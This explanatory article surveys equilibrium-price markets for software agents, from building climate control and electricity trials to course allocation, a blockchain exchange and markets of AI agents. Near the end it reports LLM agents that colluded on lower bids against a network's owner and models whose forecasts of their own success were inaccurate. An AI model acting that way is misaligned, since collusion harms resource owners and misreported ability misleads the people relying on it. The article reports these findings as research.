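Without trade, the three offices' losses are the squares of 3, 1 and −1, so the total value is −11. After the trade, each office misses its target by 1, and the total is −3. The first office gets all of the gain of 8. If it pays 2.67 to each of the others, all three are better off by 2.67, so the allocation without trade was not Pareto optimal. Likewise, no allocation that falls short of the highest total is Pareto optimal, because moving to the highest total lets the agents that gain compensate those that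 lose and still have something left. By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, so it must reach the highest total.

This reasoning holds only if agents can always pay. Karlsson and colleagues let an agent's money take any value, including negative ones. If the first office had no money and could not borrow, it could not pay the compensation, and an allocation with a lower total could be Pareto optimal.

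Prices also give an upper limit on the total value that any method can achieve. If every agent chooses its favourite change in supply at a given price, no redistribution of the air can have a higher total value than the sum of the resulting utilities. This is because the payments in a redistribution cancel out and no agent can do better than its favourite. The limits for the three offices are as follows.

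| Price | Air wanted minus air offered | Limit on total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −2.25 |

The limit is tightest at the clearing price, where it equals the value that the market achieves, so no central optimiser, other kind of market or system of negotiation can exceed −3. Ygge and Akkermans concluded that a contract net for the building could only reach the same allocation in a different way. In their example, an auctioneer hands out air in small portions, each to whichever agent would pay most for it. This would end close to the equilibrium but take far more computation.

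Karlsson and colleagues note that the conditions that make a problem hard for conventional methods tend to make it hard for a market too. The office problem is easy for both because each agent's loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function.

Realistic trading can even take more computing time. In 1992 Dimitri Bertsekas published an auction algorithm for matching people with objects, one each, so that the total value is as high as possible. Suppose one bidder values two objects at 800 and 100, and another values them at 400 and 300. In Bertsekas's algorithm, a bidder raises the price of its favourite object by the full difference between its best and second-best options. The first bidder offers 700 for the first object, the second bidder turns to the other object, and the auction ends after two bids. Self-interested bidders would raise the price only as far as they had to. With steps of 1, they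 would need about a hundred bids to reach a price of 100, at which the second bidder would switch to the other object.

Karlsson and colleagues timed Bertsekas's version against three others and found that the more realistic methods were slower. The only reason for a designer who controls all the agents to use a slower method is that realistic behaviour may be easier to understand. Karlsson and colleagues considered this trade-off between speed and ease of understanding an open and interesting question.

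### What the comparison leaves out

Ygge and Akkermans stress that the problem they solved, taken from Huberman and Clearwater, is simpler than running a real building. Engineers rarely use the plain controller that they tested. The average temperature also matters at least as much as the spread, and occupants had no reason to report their preferences honestly. Ygge and Akkermans suggest minimising cost instead, and charging occupants for the energy they use, so that exaggerating costs them money.

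The proof that no scheme can do better also assumes that the offices are independent, which they are not. Each office can use at most half of the air that reaches it, so the last office on the pipe can get a unit only if two units reach it. The amount of air the previous office takes therefore affects how much the last one can use, and the utility functions don't account for this. A controller that took the whole pipe into account might do better than the market.

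Both methods also plan only one minute ahead, although an office stores heat and could be cooled before the afternoon shortage. Planning ahead made a difference in work on electricity loads. Claessen's *Smart grid control* (2012) compared IntelliGator, a real-time system based on a Walrasian market, with Triana, which uses global planning. According to *Comparative analysis of tertiary control systems for smart grids* (2014), IntelliGator was good at reducing peak demand, while Triana also levelled demand between the peaks. The two systems differ in more than one way, so the result doesn't show that markets are worse than planners. A market can also plan ahead if it sells future resources as separate goods, as FreeWalk's bandwidth market did.

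Ygge and Akkermans conjectured more generally that an equilibrium market matches the best central controller with access to all local data, provided that agents take prices as given, an equilibrium exists, and the system's performance is a sum of local contributions. Hommelberg, Warmer and colleagues describe a 2004 theorem by Akkermans and two co-authors that develops this idea. Under this theorem, markets with changing prices can allocate scarce resources optimally both for each agent and overall, and when nothing is scarce, the system behaves like a set of independent controllers. In the building, this second case corresponds to a price of zero, at which every office receives exactly the φ that its own controller computes.

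The advantages that Ygge and Akkermans still claim for markets concern design more than performance. Prices and demands mean the same thing for every kind of agent, including agents that don't control a temperature. The controller's rule compares each office's deviation with the average, so it can't include a computer that needs cooling power for some other purpose. Markets for different goods can also connect to each other. PNNL, a US national laboratory, designed a building market in which zones buy cool air from an agent for the air handler and chiller, and that agent buys the electricity to produce it. When electricity gets more expensive, the price of air rises too, and the zones' agents need no information about the power grid.

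Another common argument for markets is that they scale better. Kok (2010), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid, from Concept towards Market Introduction*, expects central control of very large numbers of devices to run into limits of computation and communication. His market adds up demand functions in a tree, where each program combines the functions from two others and passes on the total, so doubling the number of devices adds only one step. But an average can be computed in the same kind of tree, so for a problem as simple as the office building, a controller that needs only averages would scale just as easily. The market has an advantage at scale when the agents differ so much that no simple average describes their needs.

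## Where has equilibrium pricing been used in practice?

Most of the field trials have been in electricity. Many devices can delay using power (a water heater with a full tank can wait an hour), so a market can shift their demand by charging more at busy hours. Ygge and Akkermans began this work in 1996 with *Power Load Management as a Computational Market*, in which every load was an agent. Their price search stayed fast in simulations with about a thousand agents. Their 1999 HOMEBOTS system was field-tested and priced electricity in several future periods as separate goods, so a heater could compare the price of power now with the price tonight.

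### PowerMatcher

PowerMatcher, which Dutch researchers have developed since 2004, uses a simpler market whose only good is electricity in the current interval. *Dynamic Pricing by Scalable Energy Management Systems* (Kok, Roossien and colleagues, 2012) describes how, in Kok's tree of programs, concentrators add up the devices' demand functions and an auctioneer at the root sets the price.

For example, suppose a few houses contain these devices:

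- a heat pump with a cold storage tank, which will draw 2 kW at any price below 30 cents
- a heat pump with a warm tank, which will draw 2 kW only below 15 cents
- a boiler that also generates electricity, and will supply 1 kW at any price above 20 cents
- solar panels that supply 1 kW at any price.

At 18 cents, the devices' demand is 2 kW and their supply is 1 kW. Between 20 and 30 cents, both are 2 kW, so the market clears. The first heat pump runs on power from the neighbours' boiler and panels, and the second waits.

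This is a single WALRAS auction. There is only one price to find, so clearing the market can't unbalance another one, and each device sends its curve once. But the price contains no information about the next interval, so each agent has to judge from its own tank whether it can safely wait.

An early test used such a market, PowerMatcher, to reduce the imbalance caused by wind power, which is the gap between the power a supplier has scheduled and the power it delivers. According to *Field tests applying multi-agent technology for distributed control*, PowerMatcher cut the imbalance by more than 40%, though some of the devices were simulated.

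The best-known trial, PowerMatching City, connected 22 households near Groningen. Twelve had heat pumps and ten had small boilers that also generated electricity, and each unit had a 210-litre tank that let it run before or after the household needed the heat. A 2.5 MW wind turbine stood outside the district, and the researchers digitally scaled down its output to match 22 homes. Kok and colleagues report that the households absorbed up to 60% of the turbine's imbalance. In a separate test, the peak load at their shared substation fell by 15%.

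No trial came near the size of a utility's customer base, so the developers also tested the software at the scale of a million households. They arranged the tree in three layers, with 100 households under each of 10,000 concentrators and those concentrators under 100 larger ones. One branch contained real homes, and programs simulated the data traffic of the rest. A new price took four minutes on average to reach the devices, against a target of five. Kok and colleagues attribute most of the delay to design choices in the test setup and estimate that it would take 30 seconds without them. The test shows that prices would arrive in time at this scale, but not how a million households would respond to them.

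A larger trial in The Hague showed how much load a price can shift in practice. The PowerMatcher project equipped a new complex of 300 apartments with heat pumps in 2012. Measurements covered about 150 of the pumps, and Heat Pumping Technologies (2024) reports that about 21% of their total power was flexible, depending on the weather and the season. When the apartments needed little heat, the system could not shift enough load to do its job, because it could only delay pumps that were going to run.

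PowerMatching City later grew to 40 households, according to *End user research in PowerMatching City II*. PowerMatcher's own *PowerMatching city results* (2015) projects possible net gains of up to 3.5 billion euros from the consumer market. By 2016 about 1,000 households and industrial sites had PowerMatcher, according to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2016). The FlexiblePower Alliance Network still publishes the code, but most of its recent repositories concern S2, which standardizes communication between devices and energy managers in buildings and does not require a market.

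### The Olympic Peninsula trial

The American trial ran from early 2006 to March 2007 in an area of Washington State whose transmission lines were close to their limit. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes it in detail. A central program collected bids and offers over the internet and cleared the market every five minutes, more than 100,000 times. The participants were 112 homes, an office building, municipal water pumps and several generators. The homes were divided evenly among three kinds of contract and a control group, so only about 28 faced the real-time price.

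Residents didn't write demand functions. Each chose a preferred temperature and a comfort setting, and the thermostat calculated a bid:

bid = average price + (current temperature − preferred temperature) × k·σ / (limit − preferred temperature).

The average price and its standard deviation σ come from the last 24 hours, and the comfort setting determines k and the temperature limit. For example, on a summer day the average price might be $75 per megawatt-hour and σ $25. A resident prefers 22°C, the limit is 26°C and k is 2. If the house is at 24°C, the thermostat bids 75 + 2 × 50/4 = $100. The market then announces one price, and the thermostat converts it to a target temperature by solving the same formula for temperature. A price of $90 gives a target of 23.2°C, so the air conditioner runs. A price of $110 gives 24.8°C, so it stays off.

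These bids are a sensible way to rank houses by need, but they don't come from a utility function. The same discomfort produces a higher bid after a day of volatile prices, even though the resident's preferences haven't changed. The welfare theorems therefore don't apply directly to the trial.

Water heaters had no thermometer that the system could read, so they didn't bid. When the price was above its recent average, each heater switched off with a probability that rose with the price. At one standard deviation above average, a heater on a middle setting switched off 34% of the time.

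The project limited how much power the area could import, and the market raised the price whenever demand would have exceeded that limit. Imports stayed within the limit in all but one five-minute interval, when the uncontrolled load alone exceeded the entire supply. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that the market cut peak load by 5% under a 750 kW limit and by 20% under a 500 kW limit. PNNL's later summary gives higher figures, 15% sustained over the year and up to 50% for periods of up to three days, without explaining the difference. The original figures are easier to interpret because each applies to a stated limit.

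Prices changed when homes used power but did not necessarily reduce how much they used. During the 500 kW period, heating and cooling in the homes with real-time prices used 14.2 kWh a day, compared with a baseline of 12.2 kWh. Much of this use was in the early morning, when power was cheapest. Some residents complained that their heaters warmed the house above the temperature they had chosen in the middle of a winter night, and project staff advised them to pick a different comfort setting.

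Several parts of the trial were artificial. The equipment was spread over many sites, but the market treated it as if it were all on one power line. All but one of the generators on the supply side were simulated. The real diesel generators took part as buyers, bidding for the power their buildings would otherwise draw from the grid. Participants still paid their ordinary electricity bills. The project also gave them an account of real money, deducted the market cost of their power from it, and let them keep whatever was left each quarter.

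PNNL's *Transactive Energy* lists two large successors, a project with the utility American Electric Power in Ohio from 2010 to 2013 and one with 11 utilities in five states from 2010 to 2015. The Ohio project used the same kind of two-sided auction, according to Greentech Media's *Results From the World's Biggest Transactive Energy Test*, while the five-state project also included the grid's expected future responses. Much of the later evidence comes from simulations. Using a model of a region the size of Texas, PNNL estimated that such a market would save $3.3–5.0 billion a year there.

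These markets are not yet in routine operation. PNNL describes a full system as a goal that still needs extensive field testing and a clear benefit for grid operators. About four California pilots, ranging from simulations to field deployments, had concluded by February 2026, according to the *Meeting Minutes* (2026) of GWAC, a council that promotes these markets.

### Computer time

Markets for computer time are older than the theory of market-oriented programming. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described one for a PDP-1, an early small computer that researchers at Harvard shared. Each user had a budget in an invented currency called yen, and more important projects got larger budgets. Users bid for hours on the machine, and a higher bid per hour displaced a lower one. Users got their yen back once the booked time had passed, so nobody could save them up or run out for good. This avoided the rush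 to use up monthly allowances before they expire.

Spawn, which Waldspurger, Hogg, Huberman and colleagues described in 1992, sold idle time on a network of workstations. Each workstation auctioned its next slice of time, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. A program could pass some of its money to its subtasks, which then placed their own bids. Programs received processor time roughly in proportion to their money.

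Neither system computed an equilibrium across all its goods. In Spawn, time on two identical workstations could sell for different prices at the same moment, because nothing forced prices to match across auctions.

Google came closer with an experimental internal market, described in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget, Keyes and colleagues, 2009). Engineering teams bid for bundles of resources, such as processors, memory and disk in a particular cluster. The system started from low prices and raised the price of any resource that was short until demand no longer exceeded supply, a form of tâtonnement in which prices only rise. Google set higher reserve prices in crowded clusters, and some teams moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, because rebuilding their software to run elsewhere would have cost more.

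Such markets have had trouble lasting. In 2005, Shneidman and colleagues observed that projects of this kind recurred every few years without catching on in practice. Users had to state how much each job was worth, which many found hard, and they also had reasons to misstate it. Mirage, a market for a shared set of wireless sensors at Intel's Berkeley laboratory, had this problem in 2005, when its users learned to exploit the auction's rules. A quota is also much easier to explain to colleagues, and when one organisation owns all the machines, its managers can decide which projects matter. A market has to improve the allocation enough to justify the extra effort, and it offers no improvement on a cluster with spare capacity, because the equilibrium price is zero.

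### Seats in courses

The clearest case of equilibrium pricing in regular use is Course Match, which the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has used since 2013 to allocate course seats to students. Students report how much they value each course, with adjustments for pairs that are worth more or less together, rather than bidding for seats. A program then acts as a price-taking agent for each student and buys the best schedule that the student's budget of artificial money allows. The money is worthless afterwards, so students gain nothing by saving it.

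This market has whole seats and complements, the combination that ruled out an equilibrium for the long job and the short job. In 2011, Eric Budish got around the problem by giving students slightly different budgets and allowing a small error in the number of seats. The budgets differ because two students with the same budget and the same preferences will buy the same things. If they have 100 tokens each and one seat remains, any price admits both or neither. If one of them has 101, a price of 100.5 admits only that student.

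Budish proved that prices then exist for which the total error is at most

√(2k·M) / 2,

where M is the number of courses and k is the most courses a student can take (as long as 2k is no more than M). The total error here is the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all the courses. With 50 courses and five per student, the limit is √500/2, or about 11. This would allow an error of 11 seats in a single course, or of about 1.6 seats in every course. The limit doesn't depend on the number of students, so in a large school the error is a small share of the seats.

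Prices that meet this limit are hard to find in the worst case, so Course Match searches by trial and error, solving billions of small optimisation problems in parallel. It then raises the prices of overfull courses until every class fits in its room, and gives students slightly larger budgets to buy the leftover seats. Budish, Cachon, Kessler and Othman reported in 2017 on two semesters of full use, with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. In surveys, students were much more satisfied with it than with the previous system and considered the results fairer. By 2023 a faster algorithm was in production, and it found prices with no error in the number of seats in real course allocations.

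Course Match avoids several of the difficulties of the computer markets. The school runs it a few times a year, so a slow search is acceptable. Students already know that seats are scarce, and they can't get a popular course for free some other way.

### An exchange for fifty currencies

An electronic exchange needs prices every few seconds. *SPEEDEX* (Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières, 2021) describes an exchange for digital currencies on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. On an ordinary exchange, the order of trades affects the result, because the first buyer of a currency may take the cheapest offer and leave the next buyer a worse price. Someone with a fast connection can see an order coming, buy first and resell at a higher price.

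SPEEDEX collects about 500,000 transactions into a block and gives each currency one price for the whole block. If the prices of dollars, euros and yen are 1, 1.10 and 0.01, every trade between euros and dollars happens at 1.10 dollars per euro. Trading euros for yen and then yen for dollars gives the same rate, so nobody profits by trading in a circle. The order of trades within the block doesn't matter, so traders gain nothing by jumping ahead of others in the same block, and many processors can work on the block at once.

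The offers are convenient agents because goods in such a market are gross substitutes, which gives tâtonnement a good chance of working. An offer to sell 100 dollars for euros, at no less than 0.8 euros per dollar, sells all 100 dollars if the rate is above 0.8 and none if it is below. Demand therefore jumps at each offer's limit, which makes equilibrium prices harder to find. Ramseyer and colleagues smooth the jumps slightly. Large markets also help, since one offer among millions barely changes the total, and their search became faster as the number of offers grew.

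Each round of SPEEDEX's price search takes little computation. SPEEDEX sorts the offers for each pair of currencies by their limits, so a binary search finds how many would trade at given prices. With 50 currencies, there are 2,450 pairs to search, counting each direction separately. For 20 million offers, this takes at most about 60,000 steps instead of 20 million. The search ends with approximate prices. A linear program then decides how much of each currency to trade, so that no offer gets a worse rate than its limit and the exchange never pays out currency it hasn't received.

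In tests with 50 currencies and artificial trades, four 48-core machines processed over 200,000 transactions a second, and the price search usually took fewer than 1,000 rounds. A harder test used 500 days of real price and volume data for volatile cryptocurrencies. The search reached its accuracy target quickly on 350 of the 500 blocks, and on the others it came close enough for the linear program to carry out most of the possible trades. Across both groups, the gains traders missed averaged under 1% of the gains they made.

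The operators of Stellar, a large blockchain, considered adopting SPEEDEX, and Ramseyer and colleagues built a fast prototype for it, but the design remains a prototype. Jove's *SPEEDEX Configuration Proposal* (2022) left the choice of currencies to the network's validators, the computers that approve new blocks, because finding prices takes longer with more currencies. Jove's *SPEEDEX Pricing Proposal* (2022) would have let validators propose the prices too, with a built-in solver to guarantee a minimum quality. Stellar still listed both proposals as drafts in mid-2024. For the upgrade up for a vote in November 2026, Stellar's *Protocol upgrades* highlights business accounts, signatures that resist quantum computers and faster ledgers rather than SPEEDEX.

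### Prices for AI services

Proposals to price AI services at equilibrium are at an earlier stage. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh, Farahani and colleagues study AI agents that buy services from several operators, where each service depends on shared resources. They find that the pattern of sharing determines how easy the market is to run.

Suppose a cluster of graphics processors and a network link can each handle one job. Transcription needs both and is worth 10. Translation needs only the processors, image search needs only the link, and each is worth 6. A simple rule that accepts the most valuable job first picks transcription and earns 10, while the other two jobs together are worth 12. The rule fails because the sets of jobs that need each resource overlap without either containing the other, which the paper calls a crossing. If image search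 didn't use the link, the set for the link would lie inside the set for the processors, and the rule would find the best allocation.

Clearing prices can exist even with a crossing. If the processors and the link are each priced at 5.50, transcription costs 11 and drops out, and the other two jobs go ahead. But the paper's method for making honest reports worthwhile needs the best allocation, so it can fail when the simple rule fails. In simulations, one crossing led to a worse allocation in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load, while structures without crossings never did.

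The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bundles the interdependent resources and sells the bundle as one product. This restored the best allocation among the bundles on sale, but the system accepted fewer jobs. Over 32,020 simulated runs, the market did best at medium load. Under heavy load, a simple posted price that adjusted to demand beat it in four of six settings. Lovén and colleagues ran their tests with measured workloads on an emulated system and state that they have deployed nothing.

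In Garnier's model, which is supported only by proofs, a program sends work along paths through a network of AI agents. A number β controls how strongly the program favours the path with the best score. If two paths score 2 and 1, a β of 3 sends 95% of the work down the better one, and a β of 0.5 sends 62%. Garnier proves that prices converge if β is small enough, and β must be smaller when the chains of agents are longer. A designer may therefore have to send much of the work to worse agents to guarantee convergence.

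Garnier's proof that an equilibrium exists also has a gap. He shows that his update rules have a resting point and takes it to be an equilibrium. But equilibrium requires each producer's output to be the most profitable one at current prices, and his rule for producers only moves their output towards demand, without checking whether it is the most profitable. The routing rule has a similar problem, since it always sends some work along inferior paths. Garnier's open questions include agents with their own objectives and agents whose abilities change over time.

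## What happens when agents do not behave as the theory assumes?

An agent large enough to move the price earns less than it could if it takes the price as given. Suppose a machine's owner sells 10 units of processor time to two programs, which value x units at 8·ln(x) and 2·ln(x), as in the earlier example of a resource-oriented search. Their honest demand functions are 8/p and 2/p, so the market clears at a price of 1, and the large buyer pays 8 for 8 units.

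If the large buyer reports a demand of 3/p instead, total demand drops to 5/p and the price falls to 0.50. The buyer gets only 6 units but pays only 3 for them.

| Demand the large buyer reports | Price | Units it gets | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/p (honest) | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8 | 8.64 |
| 5/p | 0.70 | 7.14 | 5 | 10.73 |
| 3/p | 0.50 | 6.00 | 3 | 11.33 |
| 1/p | 0.30 | 3.33 | 1 | 8.63 |

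The small buyer benefits too, because its payment of 2 now buys 4 units instead of 2. The owner's income halves. The total value of the processor time falls from 18.02 to 17.11, because the large buyer would pay 1.33 per unit for a little more time, while the small buyer values its last bit at only 0.50 per unit. The auctioneer can't detect the lie, because a program with less urgent work would honestly demand 3/p.

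### Speculating about the other agents

Sandholm and Ygge (1997), in *On the Gains and Losses of Speculation in Equilibrium Markets*, call this behaviour speculation. They compute the most an agent can gain by it and construct demand functions that guarantee this gain. Their analysis covers many market protocols, so switching to another price search doesn't by itself solve the problem. In the market they studied, the gains shrank as the number of agents grew. The same happens here when there are 100 units for sale and ten buyers of each kind. A large buyer's best report is then about 7.4/p, and its gain falls from 2.70 to 0.02.

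A speculator also needs to know about the other agents' demand. The textbook treatment of large firms assumes that the firm knows everyone else's demand and picks the best quantity. Suppose the large buyer does this and asks for exactly 6 units at any price. If the small buyer's demand is 2/p, the price is 0.50 as before. But if the other buyer's demand is actually 10/p, the price rises to 2.50. The speculator then pays 15 for time that it values at 14.33, when an honest report would have left it with a surplus of 3.93. Sandholm and Ygge (1999), in *Constructing Speculative Demand Functions in Equilibrium Markets*, warn of considerable losses of this kind.

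A cleverer report avoids the risk. Write the other buyer's demand as W/p, with W unknown. The price that leaves x units for the speculator is p = W/(10 − x), and buying a little more raises it at the rate p/(10 − x) on all x units. The speculator should therefore stop where

8/x = p + x·p/(10 − x).

Rearranging gives x = 8/(p + 0.8), which does not depend on W. A buyer that reports this function gets its best possible result whatever W is. It needs to know only the size of the stock and the general shape of the other buyer's demand. Sandholm and Ygge work out when such a function exists, and find that an agent can often gain from speculation even when its estimates of the others are badly wrong.

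An agent that tries to learn its influence on prices can end up with a false belief that its own experience confirms. Suppose the large buyer believes that each extra unit it buys raises the price by 1. After each round it corrects its estimate of the general price level, but not this belief. It settles on 2.7 units at a price of 0.27, which is the price it expected. Its surplus is 7.19, less than the 8.64 it would have earned as a price-taker. Another unit would actually raise the price by only about 0.04, but the buyer could find this out only by making a purchase it considers a mistake.

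In *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, Wellman and Hu use the term conjectural equilibrium for a state in which every agent's expectations come true and every agent responds to them as well as it can. In the exchange economy they study, one such equilibrium occurs when every agent takes prices as given. When they added one agent that learned a model of the others' responses, the system reliably settled, but where it settled depended heavily on the learner's initial belief. The learner could end up better or worse off than if it had not tried to learn.

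### What a designer can do about it

Changing the rules does not remove the conflict completely. With a buyer who valued a slot at 10 and a seller who valued it at 4, the generalised Vickrey auction needed outside money to give both sides a reason to report honestly. Suppose the designer instead wants a rule that uses no outside money, always completes a worthwhile sale and never leaves either side worse off. The price then has to lie between the two reported values. If honest reports lead to a price of 7, the buyer can report 5 and pay at most 5. If they lead to a price of 4, the buyer has nothing to gain by lying, but the seller can report 9 and receive at least 9. At every possible price, at least one side can gain by misreporting. Hurwicz showed in 1972 that the same conflict arises in exchange economies.

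In 1976 John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite showed that the gain from departing from price-taking shrinks towards zero as an exchange economy grows, provided that equilibrium prices change smoothly with small changes in the economy. But the artificial economies in this field are often tiny. Mullen and Wellman's network had two local sites, and a site's own switching kept changing the price of bandwidth.

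Each of the three remedies that Wellman suggested has limits.

The designer can reduce the effect of misreporting by splitting the large buyer into eight programs that each value x units at ln(x), and the small buyer into two. Total honest demand stays the same. If all ten now misreport as profitably as they can, each reports 0.9/p. The price falls to 0.90, but the original buyers' shares are still 8 and 2. This works only while the eight programs act separately. An owner who controls all eight can have them understate their demand together and regain the large buyer's whole advantage. Splitting is also impossible for a job that needs a whole machine.

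Free entry limits market power because new buyers dilute a large buyer's influence and new sellers compete with a large seller. But no new seller can enter the market for a resource that has only one source. In the transport economy, all cargo from location 1 has to use the link 1→2, so a carrier on that link that stopped taking prices as given could raise its price until the shipment was barely worth making.

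Hiding the market's structure is a weak defence against speculators. A speculator with biased beliefs may lose money, but using the function 8/(p + 0.8) requires very little information.

These remedies matter only when outsiders bring their own agents, or when the agents decide for themselves how to bid.

### Language models in a trading experiment

Language models are a new case, because nobody programs them to maximise a utility function. A designer gives a model a goal in a prompt and then has to observe what it does. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, observed models trading in a double auction, a kind of market for which economists have good human data. Buyers call out rising bids and sellers falling offers, and a trade happens when the two meet, without an auctioneer searching for a price. In 1962 Vernon Smith had people trade an imaginary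 good this way. Each person knew only their own price limit, yet prices approached the competitive equilibrium within a few rounds.

Struski and colleagues replaced the people with 11 buyers and 11 sellers run by language models. Each agent had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25, in steps of $0.25, and could trade one unit per round. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so the equilibrium is six trades at that price. On each turn, the program asked a randomly chosen agent that had not yet traded whether it wanted to make an offer. A round ended after 300 turns.

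The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models. All the agents in a market ran on the same model. Each market ran for five rounds, and the figures for the models are averages over ten runs. Dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved.

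| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Dispersion in rounds 1 and 5 | Lowest and highest efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1, 15.6 | 0.36, 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7, 28.1 | 0.58, 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6, 11.7 | 0.79, 0.91 |
| Smith's human traders | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8, 3.5 | not given |

No group of models fully converged. Only GPT-5.4 mini's markets moved steadily towards equilibrium, and after five rounds their prices were about as scattered as the human traders' prices in the first round. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, but they did not design the experiment to measure the effect of size.

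The models missed gains from trade mostly because they held out for a better price. Most of their offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the lowest offer is $2.50, closing the gap a cent at a time takes a hundred offers, so a single trade uses a third of the turns in a round. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost closed, so many rounds ended before all the profitable trades were made. Gemini agents accepted an offer when the gap was still about $0.50 on average, but their prices were scattered.

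The models also reacted to who moved first. When a seller made the first offer in a GPT-5.4 market, for example, the first buyer to respond almost always bid its own limit, which would have left it no profit if a seller had accepted. The buyer could have started low and raised its bid later.

Human traders managed well under similar rules, so the agents were mainly responsible for the failure, but the rules contributed. The prompt mentioned a cap on the number of orders without giving its size, so agents could not easily judge the risk of waiting. A longer round might have let GPT-5.4 agents complete more trades, as Struski and colleagues acknowledge, though they consider slowness a real drawback. The market is also harder than it needs to be for software. Every agent's prompt contains its limit, so a few lines of code could send the 22 limits to one auctioneer, which would find the price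 of $2.00 immediately.

Prices above the competitive level and repeated one-cent price cuts are ambiguous signs of collusion when the traders are language models. Some researchers have taken them as evidence of collusion, but Struski and colleagues saw both in markets where they had no reason to suspect it.

### Bidding for shared capacity

Language models reduce their bids together when a prompt points out the benefit. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested them on Frank Kelly's 1997 mechanism for dividing network capacity. Each user offers a sum of money and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to the offer. Offering w is equivalent to reporting the demand function w/p, so this is the processor-time market from the start of the section, except that users can report only functions of that shape.

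Users who take the price as given reach the best possible allocation under this rule. If they allow for their effect on the price, the total value can fall by up to a quarter. The loss is much smaller in the processor-time example. If both buyers understate their demand as profitably as they can, they offer 2.67 and 1.33, and the total value falls from 18.02 to 17.58.

Yao and colleagues gave two agents, both running on Google's Gemini Pro, one unit of capacity to share. Each valued it at 2 per unit. Agents that took the price as given would offer 1 each and make no profit. If each accounts for its effect on the price, both offer 0.50 and earn 0.50. When the prompt gave the agents the profit formula and told them to consider only the current round, they settled on offers of 0.50.

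Another prompt, for a ten-round game, explained that all agents would profit if they lowered their bids by the same factor, and advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents' bids fell sharply. In one run, one agent bid 0.1 and the other bid 0.2. The first decided to keep its bid low because both would earn 0.90 if the other matched it.

Yao and colleagues call this cooperation and describe the result as near the social optimum because they count only the bidders' payoffs, but for the network's owner it is collusion. The allocation is no better than before, since each agent still gets about half the capacity when the bids match, but the price drops from 1 to 0.2. Capacity is still worth 2 per unit to both agents, so the owner can no longer tell from the price what more capacity would be worth. The agents did what the prompt suggested, and the rule gave them no reason to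 do otherwise.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on the information they had. When the prompt did not give the number of rounds, they swung between short-term and long-term play. In groups of more than two, agents cooperated if they could see each other's bids. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its best bid. This matters for market-oriented programming because its agents normally see prices, not each other's bids.

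### Agents that misjudge their own abilities

In Wellman's transport market, each carrier has an exact formula for its costs, but a language model bidding on a task has to estimate both its costs and its chance of success. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) argue that a market for such agents is useful only if the agents can make these estimates well.

Suppose a task is worth 10, a cheap agent costs 1 and can do half of all such tasks, and a strong agent costs 3 and can do 80%, with their successes independent. Always using the cheap agent earns 4 on average, while always using the strong one, or always running both, earns 5. Now suppose each agent knows in advance whether it can do a particular task. The cheap agent takes every task it can do, the strong agent takes any remaining task it can do, and neither agent attempts the rest. This earns 7.30 on average, and the entire improvement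 comes from the agents knowing what they can do.

Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well six models could predict their own performance on 93 software-repair tasks from an existing test set. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt and the number of tokens, or units of text, that the attempt would use. The three companies that made these models have since released newer ones.

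| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
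| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models had similar success rates, but their forecasts of their own success differed widely. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than predicting the model's average success rate for every task. The other four models' forecasts were less accurate than this baseline, so they would mislead a market.

The last column comes from a simulated auction in which a formula turned each model's forecasts into a bid:

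bid = (token cost + $2 × chance of failure) / chance of success.

The $2 is a penalty for failing the task. Each model bid alone against a random reserve price between $0 and $1. It won if its bid was below the reserve, and received the reserve if it then completed the task. If an attempt costs $0.05 in tokens, a model that forecasts a 93% chance of success bids $0.20. A model that forecasts 63% bids $1.25, which can never win because the reserve is at most $1. GPT-5.2 won a few auctions because its forecasts varied from task to task, but it lost many others because its forecasts were too low.

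GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task, while a version that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have earned $0.385. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most overconfident and earned the most, $0.303 out of a possible $0.391. Perfect knowledge is a demanding standard because no agent can be certain in advance. But the auction's rule gives honest bidders no reason to distort their bids, so the low profits come from bad forecasts. The size of the penalty made these errors more expensive, because a model that underrates itself by 17 percentage points more than doubles its bid.

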